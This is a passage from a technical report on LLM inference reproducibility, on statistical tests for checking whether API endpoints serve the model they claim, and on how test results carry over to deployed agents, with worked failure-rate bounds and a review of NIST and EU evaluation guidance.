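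A default seed can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another. A tester who ran the same task ten times without setting seeds, with the same prompts and tool results, would get ten copies of one run and learn nothing about how much the agent's behaviour varies.

### What a replay can and cannot do

Replay is most useful for investigating a failure. Suppose an agent deletes a file without permission under one seed. An engineer can rerun the same trajectory with more detailed logging, stop just before the deletion, and change one instruction to see whether the agent still deletes the file. Without repeatable inference, the agent might never delete the file again, so the engineer couldn't tell whether the change had fixed anything.

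An exact replay of the failure ends in the same deletion every time, so the tester can't use replays to estimate how often the agent deletes files. That estimate requires runs with many different seeds. If 4 of 200 runs end in a deletion, the estimated rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 5 percent. The interval is the same whether or not the runs can be repeated exactly.

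Replay also helps a tester compare two versions of an agent. If the tester keeps the seeds and tool results fixed, any difference in the output must come from the new version. However, even a harmless edit to the prompt can change what the agent does in the rest of a run, so the tester still needs many tasks and seeds to show which version is better.

Operators can reliably replay a failure in live service only if the server was already running in a deterministic mode when the failure happened. Most operators don't accept the slowdown for everyday traffic, and LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Customers who rent a model through an endpoint can't turn on such a mode themselves.

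Repeatable logits do not stop a database or a web page from changing, so the agent software also has to record every tool result, along with the time and any retries, and return the recorded results during the replay. If a new version of the agent makes a call that the old one never made, there is no recorded result, and the tester needs a simulated tool or a saved copy of the environment. Connecting the replay to the live tools instead could repeat their effects. For example, a replayed customer-support agent might pay the same refund twice.

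## Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Customers who use a model through an endpoint usually can't replay its runs or inspect the software behind it. To check whether the endpoint matches the system in a published test, they have to send it requests and compare the replies with those of a system they trust. What they should compare depends on what they mean by "the same model".

### Four senses of "the same"

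Two endpoints may run the same weights, which is usually all that a provider promises by naming a model.

The two endpoints may also compute the same function, giving the same logits for every prompt. Identical weights don't guarantee this. In the engine comparison by Pape and colleagues, Ollama and the reference software ran the same weights for one model but gave different final answers to 27 percent of the GSM8K problems.

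Two endpoints may produce the same distribution of outputs, meaning that each possible reply to a prompt has the same probability at both. This also depends on the decoding settings. If one endpoint samples at a temperature of 0.7 and the other at 1.0, their output distributions differ even if their logits are identical.

Or two endpoints may show the behaviours that matter to a particular user, such as solving a task or deleting a file without permission, at the same rate. These rates must match if the endpoints' output distributions match, given the same prompts and tools, but they can match even when the distributions differ, for instance because one endpoint tends to use different wording.

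Comparing two transcripts token by token can show whether two endpoints returned identical outputs, but it reveals little about whether they serve the same model. Two runs sampled from one endpoint at temperature 1 soon diverge, even though they come from the same distribution. Greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several providers of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and compared the greedy replies with those from their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly. If honest providers always produce mismatches too, a mismatch isn't evidence that a provider has substituted a different model.

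### From one token to a whole run

A standard measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

$$d(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

In the earlier three-token example, a small change in one logit moved the probabilities from 49.0, 44.4 and 6.6 percent to 45.7, 48.1 and 6.2 percent. The distance between the two sets is 3.7 percent, which is also the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If two endpoints' distributions over whole runs are 1 percent apart, the probability of any behaviour differs between the endpoints by at most one percentage point.

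Testers usually compare short replies, while agents produce long runs. Suppose that the next-token distributions of two endpoints differ by at most *e* in every context, and that tools respond identically to identical calls. Imagine a pair of runs, one from each endpoint, with the random draws arranged so that the tokens agree as often as possible. At each step the runs separate with probability at most *e*, so after *n* tokens they are still identical with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The distance between the two distributions over *n* tokens is therefore at most

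$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 0.0001, this limit is 0.5 percent for a 50-token reply and about 86 percent for a 20,000-token run. Two endpoints that match almost perfectly on short replies could therefore still differ greatly on long runs.

The real distance may be far below the limit, depending on how the endpoints differ. Suppose a fault gives each token a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a character that the sound endpoint would never produce, like the stray Thai characters in some of Claude's replies in 2025. The distance then equals the limit, and 86 percent of 20,000-token runs contain at least one such character. Now suppose the sound endpoint chooses evenly between two words at each step, while the other picks the first word 50.01 percent of the time. The value of *e* is the same, but the distance over 20,000 independent choices is only about 1 percent, because the slight preference is small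 compared with random variation. Rounding differences are probably closer to the second case, but nobody can confirm that from a sample of short replies.

The limit alone guarantees that no behaviour's rate differs by more than one percentage point over 20,000 tokens only if *e* is below about one in two million in every context the agent might reach. No practical amount of sampling could show that *e* is that small. The available tests can detect many differences, but passing one doesn't prove that two endpoints are the same.

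### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted reference, such as a local copy of the weights, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each at temperature 1. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token. If *k* is the average count, the statistic is

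$$k_{\text{ref,ref}}+k_{\text{end,end}}-2\,k_{\text{ref,end}}$$

The test statistic is close to zero if replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source. To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recompute the statistic each time.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt, this test had a median power of 77 percent against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from the published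 model about as much as an entirely different model would.

A flagged endpoint doesn't necessarily perform worse. On programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the difference between their accuracies.

The test is also easy to evade, because a provider can send only some requests to a cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an 8-bit version of a large model into those of the original, the test did no better than chance once the share of 8-bit replies fell to 20 percent. With smaller models, its power was below 20 percent even when every reply came from the 8-bit version. Other text-based checks also failed to detect quantization reliably. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's text from the quantized model's were right about half the time, and asking the models about their own size or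 precision didn't give reliable answers. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Even a small share of substituted replies can affect many agent runs, as with Claude's misrouted requests in 2025.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. A test that accepts only one configuration may flag these providers, but loosening it to accept all their configurations may cause it to miss real model substitutions.

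*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much power two older tests lose when they are recalibrated to accept 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. One is the test by Gao and colleagues, and the other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks where an endpoint's reply to a prompt ranks among 100 replies from a local copy of the model. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test ever detected an endpoint that substituted another model on 10 percent of requests.

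Their own method runs each reply through a local copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising its tokens are. The surprisal *s* of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. At each position, the local copy also gives the average surprisal *H* that its own samples would have, and the variance σ² around that average. The score for a reply is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

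The tester first finds the temperature that brings the sum of all 200 replies' scores closest to zero, which accounts for most of the effect of the provider's settings. Replies that still score above 3 are unusual for the claimed model. The tester flags the endpoint if it returns more of these replies than any of the legitimate configurations normally would.

Mei and colleagues tested this method on endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. None of the 26 endpoints they classed as honest and ordinary had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 percent. When 10 percent of requests went to a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The method was weakest when the substitute was Qwen's previous release. In one such setting, it detected at most 7 percent of cases even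 when a quarter of the replies came from the substitute.

This method mainly tests whether another model wrote some of the replies. It fits the temperature, so by design it does not detect a temperature mismatch, which can matter a lot to an agent, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. It also treats 4-bit weights as a legitimate configuration, so an endpoint that heavily quantizes the model can pass.

For closed models such as GPT and Claude, customers can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It applied the test by Gao and colleagues and found that what one such service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test would not prove a service faithful, because the test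 covers only the prompts in the sample. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also takes its references from endpoints, for 16 models that include several from the GPT and Claude families. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reduces the cost by comparing single-token answers, which works because each model consistently favours certain answers when prompted to choose at random.

### Comparing log-probabilities

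A sampled token shows only which candidate the decoder picked. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the top candidates, which give much more information per request.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether an endpoint has changed over time. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x" ten times, each time asking for a single token with its top log-probabilities, and repeats this at a later date. The tester then averages each candidate token's log-probability on each date and computes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Because rounding makes the individual values fluctuate, the tester also shuffles the requests between the dates to find out how large a difference chance would produce.

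Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the two-sample text test, and could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with log-probabilities and $146 with the text test.

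They then monitored 189 real endpoints hourly for more than four months. They detected likely changes at a rate of about 2.2 a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Some of these may have been harmless, because the method responds to new kernels or GPUs as well as new weights. It doesn't identify the cause or measure the effect on behaviour. Because it uses the probabilities before sampling, it could also miss a change to the provider's default temperature or top-p.

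The main obstacle is getting access to log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them. In a March 2025 survey, Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepSeek as returning up to 20 per token and Anthropic as returning none. A customer who wants to check that an endpoint serves a particular model, rather than just that it hasn't changed, also needs reference values from a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues found that these values vary somewhat between GPU types and serving programs even when the weights are the same.

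### Checking tokens against a trusted copy

A tester who knows the provider's seed and sampling method can predict almost every token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this in *DiFR* to check replies after the provider has generated them. Their Token-DiFR method applies to software that adds seeded noise to the logits, as SGLang's deterministic mode does.

The tester feeds the prompt and the provider's complete reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the reply again. At each position, the tester adds the noise *g* that the shared seed produces and compares the highest total with the total for the provider's token *t*:

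$$\delta=\max_i(z_i+T g_i)-(z_t+T g_t)$$

The score is zero if the trusted copy would have picked the same token. In the earlier example of seeded sampling, the totals were 1.81, 2.27 and 0.67, so the second token was correct. A provider would score about 0.45 for returning the first token and 1.6 for returning the third. Rounding might explain the smaller score if the logits were noisy enough. The tester caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

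More than 98 percent of tokens match when the provider is honest, but often more than 95 percent still match when the fault is minor, so the tester needs many tokens to tell the cases apart. The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the study's three models.

| What the provider did wrong | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
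| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored the cached keys and values in 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sampled at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The small temperature change is hard to detect because outputs also vary between GPUs when the settings are unchanged. When the tester used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

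The tester also has to decide which differences count as honest. For this model, Hugging Face's transformers library produced larger deviations than vLLM did with an 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main set of honest runs, although it was running the correct weights. A user who accepted that library would have to accept an 8-bit cache too, or use a test that could distinguish the two.

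Without the seed, a tester can still measure the probability that the trusted copy assigns to the provider's tokens, but this test is easier to cheat. A provider could serve a 4-bit model and lower its temperature from 1.0 to about 0.89, so that its tokens are on average as probable as the original model's. This adjustment made the simpler test barely better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

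At temperature zero the method needs no seed, because the tester only has to check that each token had the highest logit. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this version of the method to audit five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens for each. Groq's scores were close to those of 16-bit weights and Silicon Flow's to those of 8-bit weights, the precision each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an earlier prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence, so their scores are not evidence of lower quality. A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by serving the correct model only when a request sets the temperature to zero.

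Cooperative providers can offer stronger evidence. In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's activations, which makes two tokens enough to detect 4-bit weights. Cai and colleagues instead recommend secure hardware that certifies which weights and software are running. In their test, it reduced total throughput by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests. The certificate could show that the weights are the same, but customers would still need to know the decoding settings and system prompt.

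### Comparing tool calls across Kimi K2 vendors

A tester can also compare the endpoints' behaviour instead of their probabilities. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, does this for other vendors that serve the model, because an agent depends on its tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tester replays Moonshot's published prompts on a vendor's endpoint and compares when the model calls a tool, and with what arguments, against results from Moonshot's own service. Moonshot reports how closely the vendor's endpoint matches its own on when to call a tool, and what share of the vendor's calls fit the tool's required format.

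Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors' similarity to the reference was only 61 to 72 percent in an early comparison. Such figures should be judged against a benchmark below 100 percent, because sampling makes even a single endpoint's outputs vary for the same prompt. For a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists the similarity of Moonshot's own Turbo service as at least 73 percent in results from November 15, 2025.

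In the same results, Fireworks made 1,703 tool calls, while Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 and its Turbo service made 1,984. All of these calls had the correct format, so a check of the format alone would have missed the difference. If each service answered the same prompts, Fireworks' 13 percent shortfall relative to the standard service is too large to be chance.

Faults of this kind can come from the files that accompany the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using Moonshot's prompts to debug K2's tool calls on vLLM. It advises users to choose copies of the model with an updated chat template, the file that determines how a conversation and its tool descriptions become a prompt.

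Moonshot has since added longer tests. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that AIME 2025 problems, which need long answers, expose cache faults and damage from quantization that short benchmarks miss. The newer version also includes SWE-bench. These tests are closer to what an agent's users need to know, but measuring rare behaviours takes far more runs than a benchmark usually provides. To detect a rise in unwanted actions from 2 to 3 percent of runs, with the usual 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 80 percent power, a tester would need about 3,800 runs at each endpoint.

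### Who can run each test

The table shows what each test requires. An open model's weights are public, but only the developer and its partners have a closed model's weights.

| Test | What the provider must supply | What the tester must have | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample text test | Replies | Replies from the weights or a trusted endpoint | Anyone with such a reference |
| *API-TAIL* | Replies | The weights and a GPU | Anyone for open models; the developer for closed ones |
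| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | Earlier values from the same endpoint | Any customer whose provider returns them |
| Token-DiFR with sampling | Control of the seed and a known sampling method | The weights and a GPU | The developer, or customers of a cooperative provider of an open model |
| Token-DiFR at temperature zero | Greedy decoding | The weights and a GPU | Anyone for open models; the developer for closed ones |
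| Tool-call comparison | Replies with tool calls | The developer's prompts and reference results | Anyone, once the developer has published them |

A developer can run all of these tests on its own service. Anthropic, for example, could have used seeded checks on the servers that its 2025 faults affected. A customer of a closed model usually has to rely on the model's replies, plus log-probabilities if the provider returns them.

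An outside evaluator with temporary access to a closed model before its release may find that the tested endpoint no longer exists when the public one opens. The evaluator can save a few hundred short replies to private prompts, along with the settings and the date, then repeat the same requests after release. A clear difference would show that the public service is not the system the evaluator tested. Finding no difference would rule out large changes on those prompts, but a fault that appears once in 10,000 tokens would probably go undetected in a few hundred short replies and still affect most long agent runs.

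## What a test result supports about the deployed system

People who rely on a test want to know how often the agent will fail in service. An "assurance argument" is an engineering term for a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an agent, the core argument is that the tested system failed at rate *p*, the deployed system is the same or close enough, and therefore the deployed system fails at a rate of about *p*. Extra test runs strengthen only the claim about the tested system, so the claim that the deployed system is close enough needs separate evidence.

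### How much a mismatch can add to the failure rate

Each system produces trajectories with certain probabilities, *P* for the tested system and *Q* for the deployed one. A failure, such as deleting a file without permission, corresponds to a set *F* of trajectories. Its probability can differ between the two systems by at most the total variation distance *d*, so

$$Q(F) \le P(F) + d$$

Suppose the agent never fails in 1,000 independent test runs. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the tested system's failure rate is therefore about 0.3 percent. If the tester can show only that the deployed system's failure rate is less than 2 percentage points higher, the bound for the deployed system is about 2.3 percent. At 10,000 runs a day, the deployed system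 could then have about 230 failures a day, compared with 30 if the two systems were identical.

More testing of the same kind barely helps. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the bound for the tested system would be 0.003 percent, but the bound for the deployed system would still be just above 2 percent. If the tester also estimated *d* from samples, with a separate 5 percent chance of error, the combined claim would hold with only 90 percent confidence.

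The formula covers the worst case, in which every difference between the systems is an extra failure. Most real differences probably affect wording rather than success, but a tester needs a reason to believe this before claiming a lower figure. How much the increase matters also depends on the original failure rate. If an agent fails 20 percent of the time in testing, a possible rise to 22 percent will seldom change anyone's decision to use it.

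For long runs, no practical amount of sampling can show that *d* is below 2 percent, but matching the tested and deployed systems sometimes can. If both use the same weights, settings, hardware and software, and a deterministic mode that works for that model, their logits are bit-identical and the model adds nothing to *d*, even when both systems sample at temperature 1.

The test's prompts, tools and tasks must still match those in service. If 10 percent of requests in service are of a kind the test never included, *d* is at least 10 percent. Faults in live servers can also increase *d*. At its initial rate, Anthropic's 2025 routing error could have affected a third of 50-request runs, so *d* could have been as large as a third.

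A tester with access to the live service can avoid much of this by running the test there. If the agent completes 1,000 independent runs on representative tasks without failing, the 0.3 percent bound applies directly to the service until the service changes.

### Repeated runs on one configuration

A similar problem affects average scores. A configuration here means one combination of hardware, serving software, number format and resource limits. Suppose the service runs on many configurations, and the tester picks *s* of them at random and runs the benchmark *r* times on each. The variance of the average score is then

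$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{stack}}^2}{s}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{sr}$$

where σ_stack is the standard deviation of the true score from one configuration to another, and σ_run is the standard deviation between runs on one configuration. More runs per configuration reduce only the part that comes from σ_run.

The table shows the standard error of the average, in percentage points, for four ways of dividing ten runs. The calculation uses a σ_run of 1.5 points, the median for the coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

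| Configurations | Runs on each | Error if σ_stack = 1.5 | Error if σ_stack = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.57 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

A tester who made all ten runs on one configuration and calculated the error from their spread would report an error of 0.47 points. If σ_stack were 1.5, the true error would be more than three times as large, and the tester could not detect this from the ten scores.

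The size of σ_stack depends on what varies. When Yuan and colleagues changed only the number of GPUs and the batch size, the averages differed by no more than chance would produce, so σ_stack was close to zero. Container memory has a larger effect. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment, scores differed by just under 2 points across the moderate range of resource settings. Anthropic notes that this is in addition to the 1 to 2 points of uncertainty in an ordinary confidence interval.

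Spreading runs over several configurations makes sense only if the service uses several or may switch between them. If it uses a single known configuration, all ten runs should use it too, and the error is then 0.47 points. Outside evaluators often can't arrange this because, as Anthropic notes, they can't reserve hardware for their tests as easily as a model provider can.

Standard error calculations usually leave out σ_stack. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the January 2026 release of AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two additive sources of variation, the random sampling of replies and the choice of test items. The draft also warns that the analysis may not account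 for factors such as prompt format and environmental conditions, which can shift results randomly or systematically.

NIST's report AI 800-3 presents a statistical method for separating the sources of variation in benchmark scores and applies it to data from 22 models on three benchmarks. An evaluator could extend the method to include the serving configuration as a source of variation, but would need data from several configurations.

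### Whether rounding noise matters

One view is that testers can ignore numerical noise because it has no consistent direction and is small compared with the variation from random sampling. Suppose the token that starts an unwanted action has a 20 percent chance. If rounding shifts its logit by 0.125, as a single BF16 step can, the chance becomes 22.1 percent if the shift is upward or 18.1 percent if it is downward. These average 20.1 percent, so a service in which such errors vary from request to request would show almost the original rate.

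The average accuracies that Yuan and colleagues and Patodiya measured support this view, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. A change of batch size that added 0.1 percentage points of failures would double the rate of a one-in-a-thousand failure, yet nobody could detect it in averages that vary by half a point through chance. For rare failures, the case for ignoring rounding therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic, which is fairly reassuring. An upward logit shift of 0.125 multiplies the odds of a token by 1.13, which raises a 0.1 percent chance to 0.113 percent, and an equal downward shift lowers it to 0.088 percent. The effect could be larger if a failure needed many unlikely tokens in a row and rounding made all of them more likely, or if a token were close to the top-p threshold.

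The arithmetic does not apply to greedy decoding, where a tiny shift at a near tie can change the chance of an action from zero to 100 percent. Suppose a task's result depends on one near tie, which the kernels resolve to the safe action when the server is quiet and the unwanted one when it is busy. A tester who runs the task 1,000 times overnight, when the server is quiet, sees no failures and reports an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate. If the server is busy 30 percent of the time after deployment, the agent fails in 30 percent of runs.

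The bound is wrong because the 1,000 runs were copies of a single outcome, not independent samples of what happens in service. The abrupt changes in logits that Khan and Kumar R observed make this plausible. Running the task at different loads would expose the problem, as would sampling at temperature 1, because the unwanted action would then appear in about half the runs. Testing 1,000 different tasks is also less vulnerable to this problem than repeating one task 1,000 times, because the near ties occur in different places.

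Other changes to the stack, such as Ollama's extra token or 4-bit weights, are the same on every request, so their effects don't average out. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instabilities at API providers are the biggest source of evaluation errors, and they particularly affect newer models.

Evaluators can therefore reasonably treat rounding as part of ordinary run-to-run variation when the agent samples its tokens and the claim concerns an average. This reasoning does not cover a change of number format, serving program or default setting, even if the weights stay the same. A test that uses greedy decoding needs evidence from the range of server loads the agent will run under.

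### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It builds on NIST's draft and advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the test code version and all settings. It also advises them to justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k, report reasoning effort, and state whether safeguards were on. It warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, and that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

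This covers much of what a reader needs to compare a tested system with a deployed one. But the document excludes interpreting results from its scope, so it sets no standard for how similar the two must be. It also excludes agent evaluations and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking for a faulty endpoint by comparing results on a small exploratory set with the developer's published scores. It suggests using two to five items, which makes the check weak. A working endpoint with an 80 percent success rate would answer all five items correctly 33 percent of the time. If a fault cut the success rate to 70 percent, that would happen 17 percent of the time. Five items can expose a model that fails almost everything,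 but they can't reliably detect a ten-point drop.

NIST's draft is voluntary and addresses both AI developers and organisations that deploy their systems. Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models with five runs per task, objected that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want it to make repeated runs a basic requirement, along with tests that reword prompts, reorder data or introduce server errors, among other variations. In their own tests, agents often coped well with server errors but failed when someone rephrased the instructions. A company's own system prompt may therefore move its agent's performance further from a published test result than occasional timeouts would.

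Princeton University's comment also recommends that claims state whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent with 90 percent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it gives providers a way to comply with binding obligations under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. In the chapter's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign it recognise that a risk assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

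An appendix to the Code sets standards for the main evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one standard is that the methods used to bring out a model's abilities must match its expected use, for example in computing budget, agent software and tools. The International Network's document adds that the appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate external validity, meaning that the results carry over to real conditions.

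The settings that make a test easier to repeat may also make it less like the deployed service. Seeded sampling in a deterministic mode would reduce this conflict, but the tester would still have to match the service's numerical format and tools.

The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and again under conditions that it specifies. In between, providers carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points that they define themselves. The Code's examples include elapsed time and changes in user access or inference compute. They do not include a new numerical format or serving program, but a provider could add both. The lighter evaluations need not meet the appendix's standards. Providers also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". To decide which are, they must judge whether the current model and its conditions of use are close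 enough to those they assessed.

### The configuration record and when to retest

For others to check a claim, the tester has to specify which system the claim covers and which changes would make it no longer apply. The table lists what this record might contain for an agent. Its examples and triggers are illustrative, not a published standard.

| Part of the system | Example of an entry | Change that calls for a new test |
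|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact version, or a hash of the file | Any change |
| Numerical format | BF16 for the weights and the cache | Any format not in the test |
| Serving software and hardware | Program and version, GPU type and number, caching, speculative decoding | A version or GPU type outside the tested range |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.99, high effort, output limit | A new setting or default |
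| Prompt, tools and agent software | Full system prompt, tool descriptions, software version | A new tool or instruction |
| Environment | Memory and time limits | Different limits |
| Safeguards | Filters, confirmation policy, fallback model | Removing or changing any of them |
| Tasks | Kinds of request in the test | A new kind of use |

The resulting claim might read: "In 1,000 independent runs on the listed tasks, with the listed configuration, the agent never deleted a file without permission. With 95 percent confidence, the rate of unauthorized deletion on such tasks is below 0.3 percent." The claim would lapse on any change in the last column, or on a set date.

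An operator that updates its software every week can't rerun everything each time, so the record also needs a permitted range, such as two GPU types and three versions of the serving program. The test then has to cover that range. Suppose the tester divides 1,000 runs equally among five configurations and sees no failures. The 0.3 percent bound applies to a service that uses the five in equal shares. For any single configuration, the 200 runs support a bound of only 1.5 percent. If the service might move all its traffic to one configuration, the tester must either claim 1.5 percent or run each configuration 1,000 times without a failure to claim 0.3 percent.

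The size of a retest depends on how much of the old evidence still applies. After a change of weights, none of the earlier runs count directly, and restoring the 0.3 percent bound takes 1,000 new runs without a failure. About 300 such runs would support a bound of 1 percent. If the operator can show that an update leaves every logit and every prompt unchanged, the old result still applies to the model's part of the system. Terminal-Bench already makes a similar distinction in its version numbers.

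Customers who rent a model often can't complete the rows on numerical format and serving software. They can enter "unknown", but the claim then covers only a named endpoint on particular dates, because the provider could change the format the next day without telling anyone. These customers can also check the endpoint regularly and retest when they detect a change, though the checks can miss small changes.

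Monitoring the live service provides evidence about the deployed system. If the service completes 10,000 independent runs without a recorded failure, and the monitor catches every failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 percent. If the monitor catches only 80 percent of failures, the bound is about 0.04 percent. This evidence comes after users have been exposed to the risk, so it can't replace a test before release. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

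To compare live failures with test failures, an operator needs the same records from both. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the context the agent constructed, the model's output, the action the software extracted from it, the tool call and its result, any retries, and the safeguards' decisions. If live failures exceed the tested bound, these logs can help show whether the agent is receiving different tasks or handling the same tasks differently.
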